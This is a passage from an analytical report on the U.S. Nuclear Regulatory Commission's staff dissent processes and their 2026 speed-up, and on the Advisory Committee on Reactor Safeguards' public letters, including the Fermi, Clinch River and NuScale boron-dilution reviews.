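The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* claims that only 15% of the workforce would be willing to raise a safety concern through a DPO. This looks like a mistake, since about 15% were *unwilling* in the 2015 survey. The group's better argument is that the NRC has intervened at nuclear plants where a smaller share of workers feared retaliation than at the NRC itself. If that is right, the agency should be at least as worried about fear of retaliation among its own staff.

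The NRC was slow to act on the study's most important proposal, a neutral fact-finding process to look into claims of retaliation. The EDO decided to act on seven of the study's nine proposals, and the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations* describes the agency's progress in early 2019. The agency had finished four of the 13 listed tasks. Staff had assessed the programme, reviewed old survey results, suggested questions for the next survey and decided to set up an advisory subgroup, which did not yet exist. They were still preparing options for the fact-finding process to give to senior managers. The agency was also relying on this process to satisfy a separate proposal for a comprehensive policy against reprisal.

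The report to Congress also stressed that the study was not a consensus product and did not represent the agency's final conclusions. That is fair, because several members of the working group had thought some of its ideas, including the anti-reprisal policy, were unnecessary or inappropriate. Still, the study had identified a basic gap in the surveys of all employees, which had never asked people whether they had experienced reprisal themselves. The staff had proposed questions on the subject for the next safety culture survey, but the Inspector General had postponed that survey until fiscal year 2020.

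All these figures also predate Executive Order 14300, the 2026 reorganisation and the recent departures of experienced staff, so they are a poor guide to how willing people are to object now.

### Why did cases take so long?

Under the old rules, an office was supposed to decide a lower-tier case within 49 calendar days. In 2000, the NRC Office of the Inspector General found that only one of the seven offices it examined kept to the schedule. The offices' average times ranged from 45 to 198 days. At headquarters, panels delivered 11% of their reports on time, and 81% of the files contained no explanation for the delay.

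For upper-tier cases, the auditors reported an average of about 200 days, excluding two very slow cases. One had taken five years, including three in which the EDO's office had the panel's findings but did not send the employee a decision. The other was still unanswered after six years. Including the open case raised the average to almost 700 days, and including both raised it to more than 900. The original average must have covered about three cases to produce these figures, so roughly two in five objections took at least five years, though the sample is too small for that proportion to be reliable.

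The 2002 panel found several causes of delay. Some cases were technically difficult, some waited while offices worked out who was responsible for them, and some grew as people added new issues. The people reviewing an objection still had their usual jobs to do, managers often gave it a low priority, and missing a deadline had few consequences. The panel recommended a goal of 60 calendar days for routine cases and a limit of 120 for nearly all others. The agency later relaxed its target to 135 business days, about six months, and did not always meet that either.

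Delay can do harm even when the objector is wrong, because a slow non-concurrence holds up a company that may have done nothing wrong. One filer told the 2002 panel that taking more than 60 days makes the issue seem unimportant. The panel concluded that every case should have high priority because delay damages the safety culture.

Most of the 27 filers in the 2000 audit were more relaxed about the wait. Twelve thought the agency had handled their case in good time, eight did not, and seven had no opinion. Only five said anyone had told them about a delay. Filers might have minded the wait less if someone had kept them informed.

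### The March 2026 reform

The March 2026 reform shortened both the non-concurrence and DPO processes. Non-concurrences used to take 59 business days. The agency now aims to finish them in 11 to 15, and DPOs in 11 to 21.

Nuclear News described three changes meant to make this possible. A new screening tool ranks each objection by safety significance when it arrives, and the agency devotes more resources to those that rank higher. The people assigned to a case now work on nothing else until they finish it, whereas before they had to fit it around their normal work. The agency tried the new process on two non-concurrences and completed them in 7.5 business days on average, about 87% faster than before.

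Part of the pressure for the changes came from Congress. The ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law intended to speed up the licensing of new reactors, told the NRC to consider updating its dissent process so that an objection's effect on decisions and schedules would be "commensurate with the safety significance of the differing opinion". King made the same argument more bluntly, saying "We don't want to spend years resolving an issue if it's not that important". He also said the changes would not make the reviews less thorough.

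The industry's deadlines strengthen the argument. A non-concurrence that takes 59 business days lasts almost 12 weeks, or about 15% of the 18 months that Executive Order 14300 allows for a decision on a new reactor. The order also requires a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations (Federal Register, 2026), so the staff have to write and review many new rules while they handle the new applications. If each disputed document waited three months, the agency would probably miss some of its deadlines.

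Outside supporters of faster licensing have asked for similar changes. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommended quicker DPOs, better internal communication during the process, and "off-ramps" that would let people settle a dispute without escalating it.

NRC staff had proposed much of the reform years earlier, so politicians did not simply force it on the agency. Harrison recommended in 2018 that the effort spent on a DPO should depend on the importance of the issue. Managers could then settle a minor or repeated objection without a panel, or use a smaller panel when one or two experts were enough. His interviewees also widely agreed that the agency should not make it harder to file. Spending less time on minor objections is a sensible way to keep the programme open to everyone.

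Having people work on one case at a time is probably the best part of the reform. It addresses one of the causes of delay that the 2002 panel found. It also need not make the review shallower, because three people who spend 21 full days on an objection can do more work than three people who spend an hour a week on it for six months.

The argument against this is that the agency has to rank an objection before anyone has reviewed it, when the two sides may still disagree about how serious the problem is. In the steam generator dispute, a screening tool that used the staff's risk estimate would have ranked Hopenfeld's objection much lower than one that used his own, even though the staff's analysis turned out to have serious gaps.

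The obvious solution is to rank each objection by how bad the consequences would be if the objector were right. Employees would then have a reason to exaggerate, but the specialists who screen objections could reject a rating without any technical support. Nuclear News did not explain whose estimate of severity the NRC's tool uses, which may matter more than any of the deadlines.

The check for repeat issues has a similar weakness. Harrison would have let a manager skip the panel for a repeated objection only if there was no relevant new information and the manager was confident that the earlier review was thorough and correct. The employee could still have appealed. These safeguards are reasonable, but it would be better if someone other than the manager who first rejected the objection judged the earlier review.

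We can learn very little from the pilots. There were only two, both non-concurrences, and the published result is about speed, which an agency can achieve by giving bad answers. To know whether the new process is as good as the old one, we would need to know how difficult the two objections were, whether the objectors thought the agency had answered them, and whether an outside expert would have agreed with the result.

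The new deadline for DPOs is harder to defend than the one for non-concurrences. The argument about licensing schedules mostly doesn't apply, because the disputed decision stays in force during the review. Faster DPOs still save staff time, and they help the objector when the objector is right. But several managers told the 2002 panel that even 49 calendar days was too short for a complex case, and the new maximum of 21 business days is only about 29 calendar days. The 2023 directive gave the employee up to ten business days to comment on the panel's summary of the dispute, which would take nearly half of the longest target and almost all of the shortest.

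The NRC could fix this by letting a panel exclude the time it spends waiting for test results or for information from a company. A time target is useful for most cases, but applying it to every case will encourage panels to decide the difficult ones before they understand them.

The reform also came as the people most likely to object were leaving. Of the 17 non-concurrence filers interviewed in 2010, nine were in the highest ordinary pay grade and two were in the senior ranks above it. Filers told the auditors in 2000 that employees close to retirement were more willing to take the risk. One veteran who was not afraid for himself had advised a newer colleague not to file because it would harm the colleague's career. The loss of senior staff that Commissioner Crowell described is especially bad for the dissent programme, because new engineers are less likely to notice that an analysis is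 wrong and have more to lose by saying so.

Political pressure probably adds to this. An employee who objects to a new reactor permit or a rewritten regulation in 2026 may be slowing something the President has ordered. A fall in filings over the next few years would not show how many employees this pressure had deterred, for the reason Harrison's interviewees gave.

The improvements Harrison recommended for objectors deserve as much attention as the deadlines. He thought the most helpful of all his recommendations would be an ombudsman, or someone with similar skills, who would settle conflicts early and ask everyone afterwards how the case had gone. He found that NASA, the Food and Drug Administration and the drug company Pfizer each had an ombudsman. The three changes that Nuclear News described mainly address managers' complaints about efficiency. Only the dedicated reviewers seem likely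 to do much for the filers, who cared more about the quality of the review.

The NRC handles ten or fewer cases a year, so it could check the quality of its answers in all of them. It could ask specialists from outside the agency to review every objection closed under the new deadlines, including those the screening tool ranked as minor, and to report which answers they would have changed. This would cost very little compared with a reactor review, and it would give the agency a count of wrongly rejected objections, which its previous reviewers never produced.

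## What is the ACRS, and what do its public letters do?

Since 1957, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) has had to report publicly on every application for a commercial power reactor. Congress imposed this requirement after a dispute in which the government withheld one of the committee's letters.

### The letter about the Fermi reactor

In June 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, set up a group of experts to assess reactor hazards. It created a second group in 1950 to consider where reactors should be built, and combined the two as the ACRS in 1953. *Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (Emche, Greenwald and colleagues, 2023) describes these early committees as ad hoc. The AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, could decide what to ask them and what to do with their answers.

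In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, later called Fermi 1, on the shore of Lake Erie about 30 miles from Detroit. A breeder makes more fuel than it uses. This one would be cooled by liquid sodium, as Kemmerer will be. A small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted a few months earlier. That June the ACRS told the AEC that there was not enough information to be confident the reactor could run at the Lake Erie site without endangering the public.

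The AEC did not publish the letter. Outsiders learned of the committee's doubts after Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, mentioned them to Congress. In August the AEC issued a construction permit anyway, reasoning that the companies could answer the open questions before they needed permission to operate. Labour unions challenged the permit, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. Seventy years after the AEC issued the permit, the NRC staff made much the same argument about Kemmerer's open questions.

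Fermi had a serious accident in 1966, when a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. The accident does not settle who was right in 1956, because the committee had said that evidence was missing, which was true whether or not the reactor later failed.

Congress gave the committee a statutory basis in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. If the act had been in force a year earlier, the AEC could still have issued the Fermi permit, but it would have had to publish the committee's letter.

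Two sections of the Atomic Energy Act still define the committee's job. Section 182b requires it to review each application for a construction permit or operating licence for a commercial power reactor or a test reactor. Its report must be included in the application's official record and made public unless the contents are classified. Applications to amend a licence go to the committee only if the Commission refers them. Section 29 is broader and requires the committee to advise the Commission on the hazards of "proposed or existing reactor facilities" and on whether proposed safety standards are adequate.

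The law therefore requires the review and its publication, but the Commission does not have to follow the advice. Neither section requires the Commission to explain why it rejected a recommendation. But a commissioner who wants to approve a reactor over the committee's objections knows that Congress, the press and the project's opponents can read those objections.

The letters are also easy to find later. Those from 1957 to 1984 fill six published volumes, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) Letter Reports*. Bellinger (2026) explains in *ACRS Committee and Consultant Reports* that the agency also sends committee reports to the Library of Congress under the law on federal advisory committees. In the staff dissent programme, by contrast, one office could not find its own files from a few years before.

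### Who sits on the committee

The Commission appoints up to 15 members to the ACRS for four-year terms. They are part-time experts, paid by the day, and they choose their own chairman. The committee had ten members in early 2023. Nine attended in July 2026, according to the transcript of the NRC's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026).

Members are special government employees under federal conflict-of-interest law, which generally bars them from working on a matter that affects their own finances. Members sometimes step aside, as William Shack did when the committee considered the cracked steam generator tubes. In a field this small, the rule must deprive the committee of some expertise, since someone who knows a lot about sodium-cooled reactors has quite likely worked for a company that wants to build one.

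The committee is independent of the NRC's technical staff but less independent of the Commission, which appoints its members and can give them extra work. It also depends on NRC employees for support. The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* describes two branches under an executive director, Marissa Bailey. One schedules the meetings and prepares members for technical discussions, and the other handles the budget and appointments.

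Emche and colleagues recommended that this post always go to an experienced executive who could stand up to both the Executive Director for Operations (EDO) and the committee's own members. That seems sensible. They also wanted the Commission to have more say in selecting the chairman, which is a worse idea because Section 29 leaves that choice to the members, and the chairman has a lot of influence over which questions the committee has time to ask.

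### How the committee writes a letter

Subcommittees do most of the detailed work and hear from the applicant and the NRC staff, but only the full committee can approve advice to the Commission. The full committee's agenda appears in the Federal Register, and members of the public can submit comments or ask to speak. Members normally deliberate in public, but they can meet privately to discuss trade secrets or other sensitive information.

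The drafting is also unusually public. The ACRS's *Summary Report and Certified Minutes* (2026) describes how David Petti, the vice chairman, read a proposed letter on the lessons of recent reactor reviews into the record in February. The members discussed it and agreed to continue in March, and the committee issued the letter on 19 March. Anyone can compare the two versions to see what the members changed. NRC managers do not have to give outsiders a similar view of the drafting when they answer a non-concurrence.

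A member who disagrees with the majority can write added comments, which appear under the member's own name after the chairman's signature. The majority therefore does not have to weaken its conclusions to get everyone's agreement, and the commissioners still see the minority's argument. A letter without added comments was not necessarily unanimous, because a member who disagreed may not have thought it worth writing any.

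Some of the earlier work has become less visible. Under the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS); ACRS Procedures for Meetings* (2025), the agency no longer applies the advisory committee law to subcommittee meetings. It still announces most of them at least ten days ahead and lets the public watch and comment. But the committee gives no public notice when members meet only with NRC staff to discuss a draft that is not yet public. The subcommittee reviewing the Clinch River reactor in Tennessee held such a closed session on 4 February 2026 to discuss which parts of the design were new and how to review them. The committee's eventual letter lists two subcommittee meetings on the project, but not this one.

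There is a reasonable case for such private sessions, since staff may be franker about an unfinished draft. But the choice of what to examine may matter more than anything the members later say about it.

### What the Clinch River letter says

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards sent its letter on Clinch River to the NRC's chairman on 20 June 2026, about two weeks after the full committee met. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, wants to build a BWRX-300 there. This 300-megawatt boiling water reactor circulates water through its core without pumps.

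The letter opens with five numbered conclusions, so a commissioner can get the main points from the first two pages. In the fifth, the committee supports the construction permit. In the others, it praises the design and how its safety analysis fits together, asks the staff to learn from the difficulties of this review, and lists concerns that TVA must resolve before it gets an operating licence.

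The committee then explains its reasoning about how the plant would control the nuclear reaction, remove heat and keep radioactive material in. It was fairly comfortable with the control rods, which resemble those in earlier reactors. It was less comfortable with the evidence about water flow. Only a few boiling water reactors have run without pumps, so there is little operating data to check the calculations against, especially at startup and low power. The committee called this a "validation data gap" and wanted tests at the first plant to fill it.

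Its most interesting point is about the isolation condensers, which cool the reactor after a shutdown by condensing steam and passing the heat to pools of water. They also protect the reactor from excessive pressure, because the design has no safety valves for that purpose. The committee agreed that the three condensers were highly unlikely to fail together. But it pointed out that an interaction nobody had examined had completely disabled this kind of cooling at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 in Japan.

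The letter records that, in a meeting on 7 April, TVA said its application for an operating licence would describe how the plant could cope if all three condensers failed. It also notes that a physical interlock, one of the features that make a joint failure unlikely, was missing from TVA's written safety analysis, and that TVA had said it would add it there. Both were spoken assurances about an unfinished design. Now that they are in a public letter, the NRC staff and the committee can check in a few years whether TVA has kept them, and TVA would find it awkward to drop them quietly.

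The Kemmerer letter works in a similar way. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found that TerraPower's safety analysis was unclear about how the company would judge accidents expected less than about once in two million years. TerraPower said it would closely examine any accident expected at least once in ten million years, and any accident, however rare, that could give someone at the site boundary a fatal dose of more than 1,000 rem. The committee included both thresholds in its letter and said it expected to review the results later.

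The designer of the Clinch River reactor had organised its safety case around five layers of protection. This approach fits awkwardly with some of the NRC's older rules. For example, it treats some of the more frequent minor upsets differently from how earlier applicants did. In its letter, the committee raised concerns but also encouraged the NRC to be flexible about such methods. The staff had not finished reviewing the method itself but had decided that a construction permit did not depend on it, and the committee accepted this.

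An outsider would find it hard to judge whether the committee was too easy on the staff, because the draft safety evaluation it reviewed was not public. No member added comments, and the letter does not record a vote.

### Does anyone have to reply?

The committee can ask the NRC staff for a written response. The NRC's index of the committee's 2011 letters gives a response date for some letters and "No Response Required" for others. The committee wrote about the AP1000, a large water-cooled reactor, on 19 September 2011, and the staff answered on 12 October.

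These exchanges can continue for several rounds. On 8 June 2011, the EDO wrote to the committee about guidance on computers in nuclear safety systems. The committee replied on 11 August, and the next response is listed in the index under 30 January 2012. The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) 2012 Letter Reports* includes two more replies to EDO letters, which the committee sent on consecutive days in December 2012.

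A reply sent on behalf of Satorius in 2014, when he was EDO, shows the usual form. A polite covering letter encloses the staff's answers, including one about protecting equipment from debris thrown by a tornado. Copies went to the NRC's chairman and the other four commissioners, which let them compare the committee's points with the answers, as anybody else can. An employee who files a non-concurrence has no guarantee that the commissioners or the public will be able to make that comparison.

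In both the Clinch River and Kemmerer letters, the committee said it was not requesting a formal response. This saves the staff some work, and most of the concerns were for the companies to address before they apply to operate. But the Clinch River letter also recommended that the staff work out how to reconcile newer safety methods with the NRC's rules for future applications. Without a formal response, outsiders may never find out whether the staff agreed. The committee would do better to ask for a short reply whenever it recommends something to the staff.

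### How a staff objection can reach the committee

The rules for non-concurrences and DPOs both allow an employee to take an open case to a public ACRS meeting. The committee's members are technically knowledgeable and do not work for the managers who rejected the objection. They also have direct access to the commissioners. The NRC (2026) scheduled a public meeting between the committee and the commissioners for 5 June 2026.

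This could make a difference because the commissioners generally will not second-guess the staff's technical findings, but they are more likely to take an argument seriously if the committee has adopted it in a letter. The committee also benefits, because NRC managers usually present an agreed staff position, and a member who knows where the reviewers disagreed can ask much better questions about it.

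However, the committee does not have to rule on the employee's objection or even mention it. The reactor proposed for Clinch River is the same design that the April 2025 non-concurrence about "safe shutdown" concerned. Managers rejected that objection in July 2025, and the committee's letter a year later does not discuss it. Perhaps the members knew about the dispute and thought it unimportant at this stage, or perhaps nobody told them. The staff could easily remove this doubt by giving the committee a list of every non-concurrence and DPO connected with an application, including the closed ones.

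An employee may also find the meeting intimidating. Emche and colleagues recommended that members not "criticize, badger, or undermine" people who cannot answer a question on the spot, and that the chairman prevent individual members from discouraging staff from expressing their views. A dissenter would face this questioning in front of their own managers.

The bigger limitation is that an employee needs a committee meeting on the right subject. The Region III staff who objected to the new inspection threshold in 2025 would probably have struggled to find one, because the committee had by then been told to concentrate on its minimum legal duties.

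### How much should the committee review?

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports faster licensing of advanced reactors, published the study by Emche and colleagues in March 2023. Its five authors, one of whom was former NRC commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield, interviewed more than 35 people, including current and former committee members, former commissioners and former NRC staff. The interviews took over 100 hours in total.

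The interviewees overwhelmingly thought the committee could be valuable, and all of them thought it needed to change. Most wanted shorter reviews with a narrower scope. They argued that the law dates from a time when almost every reactor was a new design and the AEC's staff had little experience, but that the NRC's staff now know as much about ordinary water-cooled reactors as some of the committee's members do. Reviewing every copy of a reactor as fully as the first is a poor use of time.

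Some interviewees also complained that members asked questions that interested them but had little to do with safety. These questions cost applicants money, because the NRC bills them directly for the hours its staff spend preparing for and attending the meetings. The NRC covers the committee's own costs through the annual fees it charges the industry. The study recommended that Congress exclude both costs from the amount the NRC must recover through fees. This is a good idea regardless of how broad the committee's scope should be, because companies would have less reason to resent its questions.

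The interviewees disagreed about where the committee had helped. In 2019 the committee told the Commission that digital control systems were among the subjects on which its work was most effective, but some interviewees blamed the committee for the industry's slow adoption of them. Several praised its work on new questions, such as how large an area around an advanced reactor needs an emergency plan.

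One of the study's recommendations could be harmful. Under it, the committee would treat its review of a method in a company's technical report as final and not reopen the subject when an application arrives. For example, the committee reviewed the BWRX-300's approach to isolating the reactor and controlling its pressure in 2020. Under a strict version of this rule, it might not have been able to ask in 2026 what would happen if all the isolation condensers failed. Such problems often become visible only when someone sees how the parts of a design fit together.

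President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. Section 4(b) requires the committee's personnel and functions to be "reduced to the minimum necessary" to meet its statutory obligations, and its reviews of permits and licences to focus on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy" (White House, 2025). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Government Executive (2025) that this was counterintuitive, because the committee had been adding members and expertise to deal with new designs.

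An executive order cannot repeal section 182b, so the committee must still review every new power reactor. An order can more easily restrict the committee's other work. The NRC's *737th Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026), the Federal Register notice for the July meeting, says that the committee will undertake other work only "as directed by the Commission". The notice also misquotes the order, changing "novel or noteworthy" to "novel and noteworthy". Read literally, the notice would prevent the committee from considering a serious problem with a familiar technology, which the order allows it to do.

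The NRC has also read the statute's requirements narrowly. Its web page on the committee lists the minimum functions as reviewing new reactor facilities and proposed safety standards. But section 29 also requires the committee to advise on the hazards of existing reactors, which are nearly all the reactors that could have an accident today.

The February 2026 minutes show the effect on the committee's choices. The members went through a list of technical reports from reactor and fuel companies to decide which to review. Of the first five, they took up only one, about a new chromium coating for fuel rods. Most of these decisions look reasonable. For example, the committee had already seen several similar designs for walls made of steel and concrete, and had never had any comments on them.

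The ACRS's decision not to review a Westinghouse report on a computer model is harder to understand. The company wanted to use the model to analyse sudden disturbances in a reactor, including cases where the control rods fail to shut it down. Its method allowed some of the fuel rods to fail but did not model what the damaged fuel would do next. According to the ACRS minutes, this "raises questions about the sufficiency of the safety demonstration". In September 2025 the committee voted to review the report. In November three members met the NRC staff, who acknowledged the concern and said they were considering how to describe it in their evaluation. The committee then decided against a review, on the grounds that the report's methods were neither novel nor significant for safety. It expected to discuss damaged fuel later, as part of a wider change to the rules.

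The committee gave up the chance to write a public letter about a gap it had found, though dealing with the question for all companies at once may well be more efficient. It is also odd to call a method insignificant for safety right after questioning whether it demonstrates safety.

The committee is still active. The NRC's *2026 Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) Meeting Schedule and Related Documents* listed ten full meetings, the same number as in 2023, and the committee was looking for another member in July. In February, its upcoming work included a reactor at Long Mott in Texas, a four-reactor plant at Amarillo and the many new rules required by the executive order. At the July meeting, it set aside a single day to hear about and begin deliberating on a proposed rule covering reactor licensing, safety oversight and siting, with more time over the next two days if needed.

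The committee's recent reactor reviews do not seem to have caused much delay. The Kemmerer letter came 39 days after the first subcommittee session on the application, and the NRC staff finished their safety evaluation well ahead of the original schedule. The staff also finished the Clinch River evaluation early, and they expected that whole review to take about 16,500 staff hours instead of 25,000, according to Nuclear News' *Clinch River construction permit recommendation follows safety evaluation*. Supporters of the order could reply that the committee became quicker under pressure, and they may be partly right. But because the committee is now quicker, there is less to gain from cutting its work further.

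Follow-up work is probably most at risk. In the steam generator dispute, the committee went back three years later to ask what the staff had learned. In September 2025, it finished its current work on a chemical reaction that is damaging concrete at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. Around the same time, the NRC recorded the committee's promise to follow the restart of a plant with cracking in its steam generator tubes. Under the July 2026 notice, the committee may need the Commission's direction to keep that promise. The Commission could solve this by giving the committee standing permission to check what happened to its earlier recommendations.

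## Have the ACRS's letters changed decisions?

In 2020 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) noticed that a small reactor designed by NuScale Power might restart after an accident had shut it down, and the company changed the design. This is the clearest recent case of the committee changing an outcome, although its questions at meetings seem to have had more effect than its letters. The committee later supported the design even though part of the problem was unsolved. In most other cases the committee endorses the staff's position, or so many people want the same change that the committee's contribution is hard to isolate.

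### Pressure vessels and emergency cooling in the 1960s

A reactor's pressure vessel is the thick steel container around the core. If it burst, emergency cooling water could drain away from the fuel, and the containment building might also break open. In a letter to AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg, the committee agreed with the industry that a burst was very improbable, but thought it "desirable and possible" to make some provision for one in future designs. A copy of the letter is in the NRC's file on the Indian Point 2 reactor in New York.

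The letter seems to date from November 1965. A researcher who relied on the NRC's index, *ACRS 1965 Letter Reports*, could miss it, because the three entries for that month are all about individual reactors and test facilities.

The committee also wanted better evidence about emergency cooling. In another letter, apparently from 1965, it recommended studying whether existing and planned experiments would be enough to predict a "blowdown", the violent escape of water after a pipe breaks. Elsewhere it called for tests of core sprays and flooding systems under accident conditions, and for practical ways to inspect pressure vessels during their working lives.

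The NRC's *ACRS 1966 Letter Reports* lists reports on Indian Point 2 and on Dresden 3, in Illinois, both dated 16 August 1966. The committee asked to see the final design of Indian Point 2's emergency cooling system before the owner, Consolidated Edison, irrevocably committed itself to building it. The licensing board remarked that the committee had not expressed this concern in earlier reports. At least one reader of the board's decision asked whether the company was actually obliged to submit the design in time, a question that applies to the requests in any advisory letter.

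The committee eventually received some of the research. Donald F. Knuth, who directed the NRC's reactor safety research, reported on a test of a vessel with a crack right through its wall and sent a copy to the committee's office. He concluded that such a crack would not cause a catastrophic failure if the steel was warm enough to be tough, even at about 3,750 pounds per square inch, the highest pressure predicted for an accident in a pressurised water reactor. The vessel would therefore still hold emergency cooling water.

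By then the NRC had replaced the AEC, so the answer came at least nine years after the letter to Seaborg. The test supports the committee's original view that a sudden failure was very unlikely. The AEC and the industry had their own reasons to find out whether these vessels could burst, so the letters may not have caused the research.

### How could a shut-down NuScale reactor restart?

At the end of 2016, NuScale applied for certification of its design, which would let customers build it without reopening most design questions. A plant would have up to 12 small reactors in a shared pool, each producing about 50 megawatts of electricity. The cooling water circulates without pumps. The core heats the water, which rises through a central channel (the riser), then cools and sinks through an outer channel (the downcomer) and flows back into the core.

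The water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons. Together with the control rods, the boron keeps the chain reaction from starting again after a shutdown. The committee worried about the following sequence:

1. A small pipe breaks, for example, and the control rods drop into the core. The chain reaction stops, but the fuel still gives off heat.
2. Water boils in the core. Most of the boron stays behind in the liquid, so the steam carries almost none.
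3. The steam condenses on cold surfaces, and the nearly boron-free water collects in the downcomer.
4. Within a few hours, the water in the downcomer may contain too little boron to prevent a chain reaction.
5. Something pushes this water into the core before it can mix with the borated water there. The operators might do this themselves while trying to refill the reactor. The chain reaction restarts, perhaps fast enough to damage the fuel.

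Engineers already knew about a similar problem in large pressurised water reactors, and the NRC's compilation of the committee's 2004 reports includes a report on it. The NRC staff had also asked NuScale in 2018 to show that the core would stay cool after the worst dilution event. The committee added the finding that NuScale's analysis had missed an important way for the hazard to arise in this particular reactor.

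### What the committee found and what NuScale changed

The committee at first reviewed the application chapter by chapter. In September 2019 it switched to having individual members check the chapters while the whole committee concentrated on five subjects that cut across them, including boron dilution. In slides for the commissioners that year, the committee described this approach as less work for the staff and the company.

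On 11 February 2020 the staff completed an advanced safety evaluation with "no open items". At meetings later that month, committee members raised the problem of diluted water in the downcomer, and on 27 February NuScale filed an internal report admitting errors in its analysis. The NRC's *Supervisor's evaluation* states that the company's report followed those meetings. It was written by a staff manager who had no obvious reason to flatter the committee. This is unusually good evidence of the committee's influence, because the staff had apparently finished reviewing the subject two weeks earlier.

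In April, NuScale told the committee that it would change the logic that opens the emergency cooling valves. The NRC staff asked the company about other scenarios that the change did not seem to cover. Jose March-Leuba, a committee member, objected that ten valves would all have to work and called them "10 single failure points", according to Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project*.

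NuScale submitted its design changes on 20 May. It added holes in the riser wall that let borated water reach the downcomer, and adjusted the signals that open the emergency valves. On 1 June, the ACRS wrote in *NuScale Areas of Focus* (2020) that it could not finally judge whether the design was safe while it still had doubts about dilution. It also doubted NuScale's estimate that each reactor would suffer core damage about three times in 10 billion years, because the calculation left out dilution.

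Eight weeks later, the ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (29 July 2020) supported certification. It accepted that the changes worked until the emergency valves opened. The staff had checked the company's analysis for the first 72 hours. But once the valves open, the water level drops below the new holes, which then no longer help. The operators also have no instrument that shows where the boron is.

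The committee left this second half of the problem to whichever company later applies for a combined licence to build and operate a plant. That company would have to work out how to refill the reactor safely and add dilution accidents to its risk assessment, and the committee asked to review both.

This is hard to reconcile with the June letter, because the committee had identified an accident that might damage the core and no one had yet demonstrated a way to recover from it. The best defence is that certification does not allow anyone to operate a reactor, and the recovery depends partly on pumps and pipes that NuScale had not yet fully designed. NuScale also added a statement to its application that any recovery must take dilution into account. But if the solution is to change the reactor itself, that would have been easier before certification.

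The arguments continued after the report. Margaret Doane, then the NRC's executive director for operations, replied on 25 August that the staff "acknowledges the ACRS request" for later reviews (World Nuclear News, *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review*). March-Leuba's *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module* (2020) described three ways in which refilling the reactor might sweep diluted water into the core. As far as he knew, nobody had fully analysed them. He thought the analysis could reasonably wait until NuScale had designed the rest of the plant, but wanted it finished before the NRC issued a combined licence.

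On 4 November the ACRS (2020) told Doane that it disagreed with the staff's response to three of the conclusions in a separate letter about boron, and that it did not want a reply. The committee had no further way to press the point, but it had left a public record, including March-Leuba's memorandum, for the next reviewer.

### An NRC engineer objected too

Shanlai Lu, a senior nuclear engineer who had worked on the staff's review, filed a non-concurrence in July 2020. Lu (2020) explained in *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events* that committee members had prompted it by asking, at a meeting on 3 June, what would happen if the operators tried to refill the reactor after the emergency valves opened. Lu investigated and concluded that the company's changes were not enough.

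He considered three ways of refilling the reactor: spraying cold water in at the top, injecting it into the riser, or flooding the surrounding containment vessel. From preliminary calculations, he estimated that the spray could replace all the water in the core with diluted water in less than a minute, adding about 21 dollars of reactivity. One dollar is the margin between a steady chain reaction and one that grows almost instantly, so he expected the core to fail even with all the control rods in place.

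Lu also estimated how often this might happen. He assumed that the emergency valves would open at least once in 1,000 years, that the water would contain enough boron for dilution to be dangerous during a third of each fuel cycle, and that the operators would make the critical mistake once in every 100 to 1,000 times. Multiplying these gives a core damage frequency of between about 3 in 10 million and 3 in 1 million per year. Lu's own upper figure was ten times higher, perhaps because he thought the valves might open more often.

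Even his lowest figure was about 1,000 times NuScale's estimate, but his highest was still below the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per year. So even if he was right about the accident, that would not show that the design failed to meet the benchmark.

Lu's supervisor agreed that NuScale had noticed the problem late and that its original risk assessment had omitted dilution, but she disagreed with nearly everything else. Operators would have to take several deliberate steps to start the refilling systems, so she treated this as operator error, which belongs in the risk assessment rather than the analysis of standard design accidents. The NRC's research office had found that injecting water into the riser could cause a dangerous surge, but only if the control rods and emergency valves had also failed and operators then used an unusually high flow.

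The main technical disagreement was over whether diluted water would mix with borated water before reaching the core. Lu thought a large volume of it could move into the core as a slug, while the research office expected currents inside the reactor to mix it first. The office had experiments to support its view, but they were done on other equipment. The question was still unsettled in October, after the staff had given the committee their answer, and March-Leuba still believed that nobody could rule out a return to power without more detailed analysis.

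Lu had suggested adding a passive system to inject boron, which he thought NuScale could do without delaying the review. His supervisor replied that the NRC should not dictate a particular design when several might meet the rules. That principle is reasonable, but the NRC could have followed it and still told NuScale that its design was inadequate, leaving the company to choose the remedy.

The managers handled the case fairly openly. Lu presented his argument to the committee on 8 July, two days after the date on his form. The manager who decided the case rejected Lu's objection, which the committee had inspired, and cited the committee's July meetings among his reasons. Lu still refused to concur at the end. The NRC's *Implementation Guidance for NCP*, published with Lu's completed form, shows that under the rules at the time the manager who signed the disputed document normally decided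 the case.

Another employee, Dr Ma, objected that NuScale's reactor building might collapse in a severe earthquake. Managers dismissed his dissent in April 2021 after a panel review, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC Must Act to Ensure the NuScale Reactor Building Will Not*. The managers replied that Commission policy did not require the staff to verify "with 100 percent certainty" that the building would survive.

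### The steam generators

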